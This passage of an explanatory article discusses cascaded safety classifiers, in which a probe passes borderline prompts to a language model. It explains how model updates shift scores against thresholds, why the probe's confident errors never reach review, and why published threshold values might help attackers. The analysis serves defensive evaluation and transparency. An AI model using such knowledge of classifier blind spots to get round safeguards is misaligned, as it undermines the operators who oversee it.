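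Such a system should improve near-threshold agreement if the language model classifies borderline prompts more accurately than the probe does. It can't correct the probe's confident errors, because those prompts never reach the language model. An update could also shift the scores relative to both thresholds. If every score rose, the probe alone would flag more harmless prompts, and the share going to the language model could rise well above 8%, which would take much more compute. The operator would have to reset both thresholds, for example by fixing the share of harmless prompts that score above each.

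Shire and Kim cite Google's work on Gemini but make no claim about any deployed system. Their study assumes that an operator leaves a probe's threshold unchanged after an update, so its results can't show whether doing so has caused problems in a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues say they leave out parts of their approach to protect the system, and they give the limits they used to set the thresholds but not the resulting values. OpenAI's developer sheet for its moderation model gives no false-positive rate or recall at any score. An exact threshold might help an attacker, and it would mean little to outsiders without the scores. Outsiders would learn more from the false-positive rate before and after each update, the recall on a fixed set of harmful prompts and the number of changed verdicts, and these figures would probably reveal less to an attacker.
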